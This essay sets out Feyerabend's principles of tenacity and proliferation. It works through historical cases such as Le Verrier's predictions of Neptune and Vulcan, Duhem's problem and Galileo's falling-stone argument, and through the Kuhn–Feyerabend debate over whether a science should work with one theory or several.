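# Tenacity and proliferation: keeping a troubled theory and inventing its rivals

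## Why evidence against a theory does not settle whether to drop it

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend proposed the principles of tenacity and proliferation together in his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist*. Under the principle of tenacity, scientists should choose the most promising theory and keep developing it even when it faces considerable difficulties. Under the principle of proliferation, they should also invent and develop theories that contradict the accepted one, even when it seems to be doing well. Feyerabend thought scientists need both principles because some evidence against a theory comes to light only once somebody has worked out a rival.

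When a prediction fails, scientists have to decide what the failure counts against. This step is missing from the familiar picture of science that tenacity and proliferation both go against, in which researchers test a theory and give it up if the test goes badly. In the nineteenth century the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced this decision twice, over the orbits of two planets, and made the same choice both times, but it was right only once.

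### Uranus and Mercury

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, mistaking it for a star, so astronomers had positions going back well before the discovery. They could not find an orbit that matched both the older and the newer observations. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, describes how the gap between the predicted and observed positions grew toward 1800, almost vanished around 1830, and by the 1840s was larger than ever. Philosophers of science call this an anomaly, meaning an observation or result that a theory should explain but does not. The theory here was Isaac Newton's, which consists of three laws of motion and a law of gravity.

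Astronomers considered several explanations for the motion of Uranus. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled tables of it, blamed the old observations, but new ones soon departed from his tables too. Others supposed that a comet had struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single impact could not explain an orbit that kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a medium that slowed the planet fitted the data, which covered more than a century. The remaining possibilities were that Newton's law of gravity did not hold so far from the Sun, or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

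Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravitation. He assumed that there was another planet in the plane of the Earth's orbit, about 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and looked for the orbit that best matched Uranus's calculated positions to its observed ones. On 23 September 1846 a letter with his result reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found a point of light that was missing from their new star chart, about one degree from the predicted place. By the next night it had moved, which showed that it was a planet, now called Neptune. But according to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), the planet Le Verrier predicted had a considerably wider and more elongated orbit than Neptune, and somewhat too much mass.

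Le Verrier had changed an auxiliary assumption, one that scientists need to draw a testable prediction from a theory. Newton's laws do not fix the number of planets. Astronomers had to assume a number before they could calculate where Uranus should be, and they had assumed the wrong one. His change also led to a new prediction, which two observers checked in a night. A change that saves a theory from an anomaly without leading to any new testable prediction is called ad hoc, and most philosophers are suspicious of such changes.

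In 1859 Le Verrier reported another anomaly, this time in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree; the modern figure is 43. Thomas Levenson tells the rest of the story in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an extract from his book. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, now between Mercury and the Sun. A single planet halfway between them would need about the mass of Mercury, and he thought somebody would have noticed it during an eclipse, so he preferred a group of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a round spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier went to question him, was convinced, and calculated an orbit within a week. By February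 1860 the new planet had been named Vulcan.

Later searches for Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, failed to find it. In 1860, observers at Madras, Sydney and the Victoria Observatory watched the Sun during the weeks when one astronomer had predicted that the planet would cross it, and saw nothing. The American astronomer Benjamin Gould took 42 photographs during the eclipse of 1869, examined many more taken by others, and concluded that no planet or group of planets of the required size was there. Yvon Villarceau, in Paris, replied in a note added to Gould's published letter that asteroids in a suitable arrangement could pull on Mercury and still escape detection. He was correct, but the reply comes close to being ad hoc, since it protected Newton's law and gave observers no particular place to look. Le Verrier predicted a crossing for early October 1876. When none came,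 a more steeply tilted orbit could explain why.

The search for a planet that could explain Mercury's motion continued into the twentieth century. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (Steffl, Cunningham and colleagues, 2013) quotes the astronomer Charles Perrine, who photographed the eclipse of 1901 and wrote that the cause "must be sought elsewhere". In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the excess motion without an extra planet.

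An astronomer in 1860 had no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. The same person had confirmed both anomalies by the same methods and proposed the same sort of repair. If astronomers had dropped every theory that failed a prediction, they would have rejected Newton's in the 1840s because of a planet they had not yet found. If they had always changed an auxiliary assumption instead, they might still be looking for Vulcan. Mercury's orbit also shows why philosophers need to distinguish an anomaly from a refutation, which is an anomaly that scientists accept as showing that the theory is false. The excess was an anomaly for more than fifty years before anyone had good grounds to call it a refutation.

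### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had described the general difficulty about ten years before Einstein's result. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that an experiment in physics can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, writes the argument out for Newton's theory. Let T stand for Newton's four laws, A for all the auxiliary assumptions, and O for the observation that astronomers predict from them. Then:

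If T and A are both true, then O.
O does not occur.
Therefore T and A are not both true.

Logic takes us only as far as the last line, which leaves open whether the fault lies in T, in A or in both. A contains many assumptions, among them that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than they are, and that the list of planets is complete. Duhem would add the theories behind the instruments, because a physicist cannot interpret a reading without them. He compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness lies from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and test each wheel.

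Duhem's best-known example concerns light. Newton and his followers took light to consist of particles, and their system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. François Arago, who had thought of the experiment, considered the particle theory finished. Duhem disagreed. The result showed that Newton's optics contained an error somewhere, but he thought that physicists who cared to try could have built another particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result. Yet he also approved of Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force Biot to give it up, but Duhem wrote that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

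Good sense is a plausible name for what scientists use to decide whether to drop a theory, but the name doesn't give them much help in deciding. Duhem, for example, had argued that Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet, as Gillies recounts, he attacked relativity in a wartime pamphlet in 1915, the same year Einstein accounted for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Duhem's claim has limits, too. Gillies points out that some hypotheses in physics do seem open to refutation one at a time. Kepler's first law states that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If enough observed positions of a planet lie off any such ellipse, the law is false, provided the telescope is reliable. The difficulty is most serious for broad theories such as Newton's, which scientists spend whole careers on and which yield no prediction about the sky until someone adds many other assumptions.

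### What tenacity and proliferation ask for

Le Verrier's loyalty to Newton is a fair example of tenacity. He kept working with a theory that had an excellent record, even though it was in difficulty. Proliferation would have required some astronomers to work out a different law of gravity in detail, even in years when Newton's law was giving no trouble. Alternatives to Newtonian gravity existed in the 1840s, but Newton's law had passed every test so far, and Le Verrier disregarded the alternatives.

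Both principles concern what philosophers call pursuit, which means working on a theory because it is worth developing, whether or not one thinks it is true. Johann Encke, the director of the Berlin Observatory, was skeptical of the idea of a planet beyond Uranus, but he still let Galle use the telescope to look for it. A group with a practical goal also has to choose what to pursue. Its research agenda is its plan of work toward that goal and the assumptions behind the plan. A disappointing result may count against the plan, one of the assumptions, or only how somebody carried out the work.

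The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the word "tenacity" earlier, and much less flatteringly, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). His "method of tenacity" for settling one's opinions is to pick an answer, repeat it, and turn away from anything that might disturb it. Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. He thought the method breaks down in practice because people are sociable, and sooner or later they notice that others hold different opinions which may be as good as their own. Peirce's believer has to keep such people at a distance, whereas Feyerabend's tenacious scientist works on a theory's difficulties and is supposed to have colleagues who are busy with rival theories.

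In a footnote, Feyerabend distinguished his principle from a rule of tenacity that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed in 1963. Putnam's rule was that scientists should keep a theory "unless it becomes inconsistent with the data". Feyerabend's principle is stronger, because it lets them keep a theory even when data contradict it and nobody can yet offer a testable explanation of the clash. It would allow a physicist in 1905 to go on using Newton's law of gravity, even though Mercury's excess remained and the hope of finding Vulcan had faded. Putnam's rule, read strictly, would not, but Duhem's argument makes the strict reading hard to apply, since data contradict a theory of this kind only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. The two also disagreed about rival theories. According to Feyerabend, Putnam wanted scientists to reduce the number of theories under consideration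 to one or none.

### The London colloquium of 1965

Feyerabend's essay is part of a dispute among four philosophers, most of which is in one book. In July 1965 the British Society for the Philosophy of Science and the London School of Economics held an international colloquium at Bedford College in London. Karl Popper chaired a symposium there on criticism and the growth of knowledge on the afternoon of 13 July. The planned main speakers were Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Feyerabend, but Feyerabend could not come and Lakatos was too busy running the colloquium to write his paper. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, stepped in at a few weeks' notice and read Kuhn's paper in instalments as they arrived from across the Atlantic.

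Lakatos and Alan Musgrave edited the resulting volume, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which came out in 1970. They describe it as a reconstruction and expansion of the discussion rather than a faithful report. Kuhn's opening paper is close to what he read aloud. But Lakatos and Feyerabend didn't finish their papers until 1969, and Kuhn finished his reply to his critics that same year, so the best-known parts of the exchange took place in writing, over four years.

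Popper's falsificationism holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper thought scientists should propose bold theories, try their best to prove them wrong, and accept them tentatively as long as those attempts fail.

Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, replied that scientists rarely behave like this. Most of them work within a paradigm, his word for the theory, model solutions and standards that a scientific community shares. In what he called normal science, they solve puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it, and when a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist and not the theory. The community considers replacing the paradigm only in a crisis, after the best people in the field have repeatedly failed.

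Lakatos looked for a position between the two. He proposed judging research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a protected core of assumptions. It is progressive while its changes predict new facts, some of which are confirmed, and degenerating when they only accommodate facts already known. Lakatos applied tenacity only to programmes, whereas Feyerabend kept using the loose word "theory" for both programmes and single theories.

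Kuhn and Feyerabend also both held that some theories are incommensurable, meaning that their basic concepts differ so much that nobody can compare their consequences one by one. The usual example is mass, which is a fixed property of a body in Newton's physics but, on their reading of Einstein's, depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. It is harder to say in what sense a later theory is better if it is incommensurable with the earlier one.

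They were much further apart on how many theories a field should have. Kuhn defended monism, the view that a field should work with one basic theory at a time, for the long stretches of normal science. Feyerabend wanted pluralism, the view that it should work with several rival theories, all the time. They had already argued about Kuhn's ideas in 1960 and 1961, when both taught at Berkeley. Kuhn kept telling Feyerabend that he had misunderstood, or that their views were closer than Feyerabend made them sound.

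## Feyerabend's case for combining tenacity with proliferation

Feyerabend and Kuhn agreed that scientists often keep working on a theory that the evidence seems to contradict. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend asked whether there are good reasons for doing this and, if so, how scientists could give up the theory without going against those reasons. He concluded that rival theories give them a reasonable way to do it, so his defence of tenacity became an argument for proliferation.

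### Reasons for keeping a theory

Feyerabend's simplest reason for keeping a troubled theory is that theories can improve. Scientists may develop a theory until it explains difficulties that its original form could not, but only if they keep working on it.

Experiments can also be wrong. Different experimenters make different errors, and reconciling their results usually takes a long time. Feyerabend thought that people should be suspicious if all the available evidence supported a single theory, even a true one. His example is Einstein's special theory of relativity. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none, as relativity would later predict. When the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated the experiment, he seemed to find one. It took about 25 years to explain Miller's result, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik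 Lorentz had given up in despair long before then, but physicists kept relativity in the meantime.

Feyerabend took another reason for tenacity from Kuhn. Scientists use the standards a theory supplies to tell good work from bad, so if they drop the theory too soon, they may lose the means of settling their disagreements rationally.

The reason Feyerabend considered most important is that scientists hardly ever compare a theory with the facts directly, because they rely on other theories to make the comparison. Duhem had already pointed out that scientists need such theories as extra premises. Feyerabend added that these theories can also supply the concepts in which people report what they see, so an observation may depend on an old theory without anyone noticing. To test Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, astronomers needed assumptions about the atmosphere, about how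 motion affects moving objects, and about whether the eye and the telescope show what is really there. When somebody invents a new basic theory, nobody updates all these other subjects at the same time, so they are often what Feyerabend called "out of phase".

In *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1975) gives an example from astronomy. If Copernicus was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large when it is closest to the Earth as when it is farthest away, but to the naked eye it looks only four or five times as large. Venus should vary about fortyfold, but its size hardly seems to change. Galileo, who defended Copernicus, admitted this and wrote that he could not get over his amazement that Copernicus had persisted. He claimed that the telescope removed the difficulty, but he could give no theoretical reason to trust a telescope pointed at the sky, because the necessary theories of the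 lens and the eye did not yet exist. An astronomer who refused to believe Copernicus until those theories were developed would have waited a very long time.

### The stone and the tower

Feyerabend's most detailed example is an argument that opponents of Copernicus used against a moving Earth. If the Earth turns, a stone dropped from the top of a tower should land many hundreds of yards from the base, because the Earth carries the tower that far east while the stone falls. The stone lands at the foot of the tower, so the opponents concluded that the Earth must be at rest. The argument convinced the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, and Galileo had used it himself in an early treatise.

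Galileo later rejected the argument, though he agreed that everybody sees the stone fall straight down. On Copernicus's view, the stone follows a curved path through space, because it moves with the turning Earth as it falls. The vertical fall that people see contradicts this only if they see all of the stone's motion. According to Feyerabend, people in the seventeenth century took for granted that they did see all of it in ordinary cases like this one. He calls such an assumption a natural interpretation, an idea so closely tied to an observation that it takes special effort to notice.

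Galileo replaced this assumption with another, that people notice only motion they do not share. In his *Dialogue* on the two world systems, a speaker imagines an artist who draws throughout a voyage from Venice to Alexandretta, in what is now Turkey. The tip of the pen travels many hundreds of miles, but only the small movements of the artist's fingers leave a mark on the paper, because the pen, the paper and the ship all make the same journey. In the same way, the tower, the stone and the observer all turn with the Earth, so the observer sees only the stone's fall.

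This explained why nobody would see the shared motion, but Galileo still had to explain why the stone keeps up with the tower after someone drops it. In Aristotle's physics a body comes to rest when nothing pushes it, so the stone should fall behind. Galileo therefore needed a new law, which Feyerabend calls circular inertia. Under this law, a body moving without friction around the centre of the Earth keeps the same angular speed for ever. Simplicio, the Aristotelian in the *Dialogue*, asks whether his opponent has made a hundred tests, or even one. The opponent answers that he is sure of the result without any experiment. The law was also wrong, since it fits neither the smaller circles that Copernicus added to the planets' orbits nor the ellipses that Kepler later put in their place.

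An astronomer who had treated the falling stone as a refutation would have given up the better theory. More careful observation would not have helped, because people would have gone on describing what they saw in the same terms. Feyerabend instead recommends assuming that the Earth moves and then looking for the assumptions that would have to change to remove the contradiction. Somebody has to hold on to the troubled theory during this search, which he allows might take decades or even centuries.

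Other philosophers have objected to this account of Galileo, especially to Feyerabend's claim that Galileo relied on "propaganda" and "psychological tricks" to make a new idea look like something his readers had always known. In a 1971 paper that Feyerabend answers in the book, Ernan McMullin wanted better evidence that Galileo had cheated as well as argued. McMullin thought Galileo was simply asking his opponents to be consistent and treat motion as relative on the Earth, as they already did on a boat. Feyerabend replied that these opponents also believed in absolute motion, and could use one idea for boats and the other for falling stones without contradicting themselves. In 1986 Alan Chalmers argued that Galileo's real contribution to science was in a later book, *Two New Sciences*, and that any propaganda belonged to his efforts to change the social conditions of science. Feyerabend answered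 that the later book does not deal with the change to Copernicus's system.

McMullin has a point, because much of Feyerabend's evidence for what people assumed about motion comes from Galileo's own description of his opponents. But both objections are about how Galileo persuaded people, and the case for tenacity doesn't depend on that. It requires only that the stone seemed to count against a moving Earth until somebody changed the theory of motion behind the observation, which is true even if Galileo argued fairly. The objections are more serious for Feyerabend's later claim that science could not have advanced if scientists had always followed the rules of reason.

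### How a rival can remove a theory

One problem with tenacity is that if scientists may keep a theory that facts plainly contradict, facts alone can no longer give them a reason to drop it.

Feyerabend's solution was to use other theories. A rival can make a troubled theory's difficulties look more serious and also offer some hope of solving them. For example, as long as astronomers had only Newton's theory, they could treat the excess motion in Mercury's orbit as a small discrepancy. Once Einstein had derived it from a different theory of gravity, it became strong evidence against Newton. Feyerabend cites Kuhn, who had also described this effect.

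Feyerabend advises scientists to stick to the most promising theory, not to whatever theory they happen to hold, and the rest of his argument depends on this. If T′ becomes more promising than T, then getting rid of T is, as Feyerabend puts it, "urged by the principle of tenacity itself". Switching to T′ does not conflict with Kuhn's reason for tenacity, because the better theory comes with its own standards of good work. But scientists can switch only if somebody has already invented T′ and worked it out in some detail, so they also need proliferation.

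Feyerabend gave no rule for comparing how promising two theories are, and a new theory is usually at a disadvantage. In 1600, observations of falling stones, Mars and Venus counted against Copernicus's theory. A scientist who compares an old theory with a new one too early will nearly always prefer the old one, so the new theory also needs people who stick to it through its difficulties. Feyerabend seems to have had this in mind when he attributed the growth of knowledge to "the active interplay of various tenaciously held views". Oliveira (2021), in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend's Pluralism*, calls tenacity and proliferation two sides of the same coin, and complains that most critics discuss proliferation as if Feyerabend had recommended it alone.

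### The consistency condition

Many philosophers in the early 1960s held views that would have ruled out rivals like T′ from the start. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend criticised two leading accounts of how a new theory replaces an old one: Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, in which scientists derive the laws of one science from those of another, and Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account of explanation. Both required that the older laws follow logically from the new theory. A consistent theory cannot contradict anything that follows from it, so these accounts lead to the demand that all successful theories in a field agree with one another. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend calls the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories the consistency condition.

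Some of the most famous successes in physics break this condition. Galileo's law of free fall states that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration decreases slightly with distance from the centre of the Earth. At the top of a 100-metre tower it is about 0.003 per cent less than at the bottom. Nobody in Newton's time could have measured this difference with a falling stone, but the two laws contradict each other, so under the consistency condition physicists would have had to reject Newton's.

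Feyerabend also gives a general argument against rejecting a theory because it contradicts an accepted one. Suppose an accepted theory agrees with every observation made so far, within some margin of error, and a rival differs from it only about things nobody has yet observed, or by amounts smaller than that margin. The same observations support both theories equally well. If scientists reject the rival because it contradicts the accepted theory, they are favoring the accepted theory only because somebody thought of it first, not because of the evidence.

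Feyerabend admitted that this shows only that scientists have no factual grounds for excluding the rival, not that they have a reason to spend time on it. A defender of the consistency condition could reply that adopting a new theory means learning a new formalism, redoing familiar calculations and rewriting textbooks, all for a theory with no more support than the old one. On this view, scientists would do better to collect new facts, which will reveal any errors in the accepted theory.

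Feyerabend thought this reply would be correct if scientists could find the relevant facts without considering any alternative theory. He called that assumption the autonomy principle and denied that it is true in general. His main example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. He believed that without a rival theory, physicists could not have recognised that it refuted a law of heat. If scientists can find all such facts without rival theories, Feyerabend has shown that they should tolerate alternatives but has given them much less reason to invent them.

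### Both principles all the time

Feyerabend questioned Newton's advice to consider alternatives only after the facts had discredited the accepted theory. Every theory has anomalies at every stage of its history, and if rivals make those anomalies count against it, it is better to have the rivals early. Feyerabend credited Lakatos with the idea that tenacity and proliferation are always present together, whereas Kuhn had assigned them to successive periods.

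Feyerabend took his historical evidence from nineteenth-century physics. In the middle of the century, physicists worked with at least three incompatible points of view. One tried to explain nature through mechanics, another treated heat without reference to moving particles, and the third was Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Special relativity grew out of the conflict between Maxwell's theory and Newton's mechanics, and the discovery of the quantum drew on mechanics, the theory of heat and the wave theory of light.

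Feyerabend thought that rival theories are always around, and that scientific revolutions look rare mostly because the rivals get little publicity. The large majority of scientists work within established views, so outsiders notice when the majority changes its mind and pay little attention to the few people who were developing alternatives all along. His nineteenth-century example shows physicists making progress with several basic theories at once. It is weaker evidence that science always works this way, because it covers a single science in a period he chose for ending in two revolutions.

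### Mill and the argument from freedom

Feyerabend thought both principles were old. He traced the idea that knowledge grows through a struggle between opposing views to the earliest Greek philosophers, and said that John Stuart Mill had turned it into a general philosophy, especially in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people understand their own opinions better when they have to defend them, and that they must imagine opponents for important truths that have none.

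In *Against Method*, Feyerabend also quotes a passage from Mill's autobiography on what happens to successful ideas. When people have lost faith in their old beliefs, they listen eagerly to new ones. Then most of them settle on one doctrine, and the next generation learns it at school without the reasoning that led to it. Feyerabend saw the same thing happening in science. Once a theory has won, its supporters stop facing serious opposition, and points they once defended with careful arguments turn into slogans. The theory may keep succeeding, but nobody can say how impressive its successes are without rivals to compare it with. This is a reason to keep rivals even to a theory that is true.

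Peirce probably did not influence Feyerabend, although both used the word "tenacity". Lloyd, in *The Anachronistic Anarchist* (1996), notes many similarities between the two philosophers but finds no evidence that Feyerabend had ever read Peirce. She suggests that Mill was a more attractive ancestor.

Mill's influence is also clear in the argument from freedom, which Feyerabend called his final and most important argument against science as Kuhn described it. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend takes the happiness and full development of the individual to be the highest value, and asks which way of doing science fits it best. Proliferation means nobody has to suppress an idea, however outlandish, and tenacity lets people keep developing the ideas that appeal to them and improve them in response to criticism. Feyerabend called it a "happy coincidence" that the two principles that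 help science progress also leave people free to follow their own inclinations. Oliveira quotes him as saying that Mill introduced proliferation to solve a "problem of life", namely how people can become fully conscious of what they can do.

In *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy* (2024), Bschir finds one of the first versions of this argument in Feyerabend's 1963 paper *How to Be a Good Empiricist*. Feyerabend wrote there that only a method which encourages variety is compatible with "a humanitarian outlook". Bschir objects that Feyerabend never explained what he meant by "humanitarian" and never argued systematically that working with a single theory is incompatible with it. The objection seems right, because if all scientists in a field freely choose to work on the same theory, it is hard to see whose freedom has suffered. Mill's concerns would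 apply if the field refused jobs or publication to people who disagreed. The argument from freedom is therefore a good reason to tolerate rival theories but does not oblige anyone to invent them.

### How Feyerabend's view changed

Feyerabend did not believe in tenacity when he first argued for proliferation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he first made his name partly as an ardent supporter of Popper. In his 1962 paper he took a Popperian line, demanding that theories "be abandoned as soon as a test does not produce the predicted result". He already thought that a proper test needs at least two theories that fit the known facts but contradict each other. He had heard Popper say in lectures in 1948 and 1952 that a refutation requires another theory, and he also acknowledged Kuhn and the physicist David Bohm. At this stage, he wanted rival theories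 in order to make tests stricter, so that scientists could get rid of bad theories sooner.

In *Reply to Criticism* (1965), Feyerabend wrote that the principle of proliferation also prevents scientists from eliminating older theories that they have already refuted, because those theories add to the content of the ones that replaced them. Tambolo (2015), in *A tale of three theories*, points out that in the same essay Feyerabend described knowledge as an ever-growing ocean of alternatives that do not converge on the truth. Popper had started in 1963 to describe progress as getting closer to the truth, an idea that Feyerabend never accepted. Scholars still disagree about how much of a Popperian Feyerabend had been. John Watkins thought that Feyerabend's later attacks on Popper were meant to hide a debt to him, while Eric Oberheim argues that Feyerabend never belonged to Popper's school.

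Feyerabend presents tenacity and proliferation together in his 1970 essay, where he writes that he calls them principles "for mnemonic reasons only". He meant the names to help people remember a piece of advice, which scientists need not always follow. Towards the end of the essay he turns against his own argument. He attributes the earlier sections to a "Popperian" Feyerabend and sets out to show that science is, and should be, less rational than that author was willing to admit.

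*Against Method* goes further in the same direction. In this book, known for the slogan "anything goes", Feyerabend says that he does not want to replace one set of general rules with another, and that every method, even the most obvious, has its limits. But he still tells scientists to compare theories with other theories, and to improve the ones that seem to be losing before they think of discarding them. Lloyd insists that he meant such passages as recommendations for doing science, and not only as descriptions of what scientists have done. Oliveira finds tenacity in the last edition Feyerabend published, in 1993, the year before he died. He advises scientists there to keep a new view of the universe until the auxiliary sciences it needs have caught up.

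## Kuhn's case for working within one paradigm

Kuhn agreed with Feyerabend that scientists should keep a promising theory through its difficulties, but he thought most of them should do so without developing rivals to it. In his view, a field learns more about nature when nearly everyone in it works within one paradigm, and finds out sooner where the paradigm fails. He presented this argument at a 1961 symposium in Oxford, in a paper called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (published in 1963). According to Smolicz (1974), his only faithful ally there was Michael Polanyi, a scientist who had turned to studying how science works. Kuhn developed the argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

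### What agreement makes possible

Kuhn used electricity as an example in both the paper and the book. In the early eighteenth century researchers had many theories of it, each of which explained some effects and had trouble with others. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin developed a theory that explained nearly all the known effects, and most researchers accepted it. They no longer had to defend their basic assumptions every time they wrote about electricity, so they could study selected effects in much more detail, with equipment designed for the purpose.

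A new paradigm starts with a few impressive successes and the promise of more. Normal science is the work of fulfilling that promise. Scientists measure the constants in the theory's equations, such as the strength of gravity in Newton's law, build more precise instruments, improve the match between predictions and observations, and apply the theory to new cases. Schindler explains in *Normal Science* that Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles such as jigsaws. People spend hours on a jigsaw because they expect the pieces to fit together, and they aren't allowed to trim any that don't. For about sixty years after Newton published his theory, astronomers could not get it to match the Moon's orbit, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. Kuhn thought this was like trimming the pieces. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the calculations,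 so the law didn't need to change.

Commitment to a paradigm also helps scientists notice problems, because they know exactly what to expect and can tell when something else happens. Kuhn treated the discovery of X-rays as a small revolution. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing an electrical discharge through a covered glass tube when he saw a coated screen glowing some distance away. Physicists knew this sort of apparatus well, but nothing they knew explained the glow. The excess motion in Mercury's orbit is a similar case, though it took much longer to resolve. Astronomers could notice such a small discrepancy only because they had already used Newton's theory to calculate the pull of every known planet. Kuhn concluded that research under a paradigm must be "a particularly effective way of inducing paradigm change".

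### When Kuhn wanted rivals

In the 1970 volume, Popper called normal science a danger to civilization and Feyerabend compared it to organized crime. Kuhn replied that he and his critics disagreed about much less than they thought. His critics wanted scientists to look for weaknesses and invent alternatives at all times, whereas Kuhn wanted them to do so only when normal science had run into serious trouble.

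Kuhn accepted that every theory has many weak spots around which somebody could build a rival. But building one takes a lot of work. In his book he had compared scientists to manufacturers, for whom "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". Scientists who take their theory for granted can study nature in a depth and detail they could not otherwise reach. Sooner or later this study uncovers severe problems, and then they know when and where criticism will be most useful.

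Kuhn gave this advice only to fields that already had a good shared theory. In younger fields, which he called proto-sciences, he agreed with his critics that researchers need to criticize one another constantly and keep looking for a fresh start. His examples were chemistry and electricity before the middle of the eighteenth century, the study of heredity before the middle of the nineteenth, and many of the social sciences in his own day. These fields made testable claims, so they met Popper's standard for being scientific, but they didn't progress as obviously as physics does. Kuhn thought they developed more like philosophy and the arts, where his advice would cause stagnation.

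Kuhn listed four conditions a field must meet before his advice applies. Its researchers must make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. For some interesting part of that range, the predictions must succeed consistently. A theory must explain why the methods of prediction work, why their success is limited and how to improve them. Improving them must be hard enough to challenge very talented people. Ancient astronomers met the condition of consistent success, because they could always predict the positions of the planets within known limits of error. Astrologers mostly did not, because they couldn't tell in advance which of their predictions would come true.

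Kuhn did not think a field could become mature simply by deciding to. Feyerabend had complained that some social scientists took Kuhn's book to mean that they should first agree on fundamentals and then start solving puzzles. Kuhn answered that anyone who drew that lesson had badly misread him. Researchers adopted Franklin's theory because it explained more than its competitors, and agreeing earlier on one of those competitors would not have had the same effect. So Kuhn's case for a single paradigm applies more narrowly than it may seem to. He gave much the same advice as Feyerabend for fields without a theory like Franklin's.

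Even in a mature science, Kuhn didn't want everyone to judge a theory alike. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but they apply them differently, depending on their personality, education and earlier work. Some will see an anomaly as the start of a crisis, while others will conclude that the person working on it isn't very good. Kuhn's critics considered this variation a weakness in his account. He replied that it may save a science, because it lets the group "hedge its bets" when even careful judgments may be mistaken. Most judgments that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong, so some scientists need to stay with the theory long enough to show how it could deal with the anomaly. Others need to be willing to give it up, or there would be no revolutions.

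Kuhn mentioned one other way to hedge, which was to divide the profession among theories according to their calculated probabilities. He thought the idea was absurd, although philosophers have since studied this sort of division of labour with formal models. His own version of hedging brings him closer to Feyerabend than his other claims do. If somebody has to risk leaving a theory before the rest of the field agrees that it is in crisis, a healthy science needs at least a few people working on rivals while everyone else thinks the period is normal.

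### Feyerabend's objections

Feyerabend made many of his objections before Kuhn's book came out, in very long letters to Kuhn about a draft. Four of these letters, probably written between May 1961 and the book's publication in 1962, are now in print, and Chang (2024) examines them in detail in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*.

Feyerabend was angriest that Kuhn seemed to be giving advice while claiming only to describe the past. He called the draft "ideology covered up as history". He wanted Kuhn to say openly that scientists ought to work with a single paradigm, so that readers could judge the reasons. Kuhn answered in 1970 that his account was both a description and advice. He argued that if scientists' habits meet needs of science, and nobody knows another way to meet them, then scientists who want to improve knowledge should keep those habits. This is a reasonable way to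 argue, but it depends on there being no other way to meet those needs, and Feyerabend thought there was one.

Kuhn seemed to believe that people cannot seriously consider several theories at once. In the letters, Feyerabend gave Faraday, Einstein and the early Greek philosophers as counterexamples. He also warned that if scientists keep pressing nature into the boxes of a single theory, they will gradually make the theory untestable. This warning does not fit Kuhn's own examples very well. When astronomers calculated the Moon's orbit more precisely, they made it easier for Newton's theory to fail. The warning applies better to scientists who answer each failure with an ad hoc change.

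Feyerabend had a better argument about crises. Kuhn welcomed them because they lead to revolutions, and he admitted that alternative paradigms may help cause crises. Feyerabend concluded that Kuhn should welcome the alternatives too, since they would bring on a crisis sooner. He thought normal science reveals anomalies only in certain directions, and he could find no crisis in history that came almost entirely from work on one paradigm. Kuhn could answer that a crisis may come too soon, because most reports that a theory has failed are mistaken.

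In his 1970 essay, Feyerabend questioned Kuhn's defence of normal science as a preparation for revolutions. This defence works only if revolutions are worth having. But Kuhn held that the theories before and after a revolution are often incommensurable, and Feyerabend argued that this left Kuhn unable to call the later theory better. He also complained that Kuhn had not discussed the aim of science, whereas safebreakers, who solve puzzles too, know that their aim is money.

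It didn't trouble Kuhn that his description of science might also fit bank robbery. He did have a standard for progress, which was that later theories solve more problems, often with much greater precision. This standard works when both theories make predictions about the same measurements. Astronomers can compare Newton's and Einstein's predictions for Mercury without first agreeing on what mass is. The standard works less well when supporters of the two theories disagree about which problems matter.

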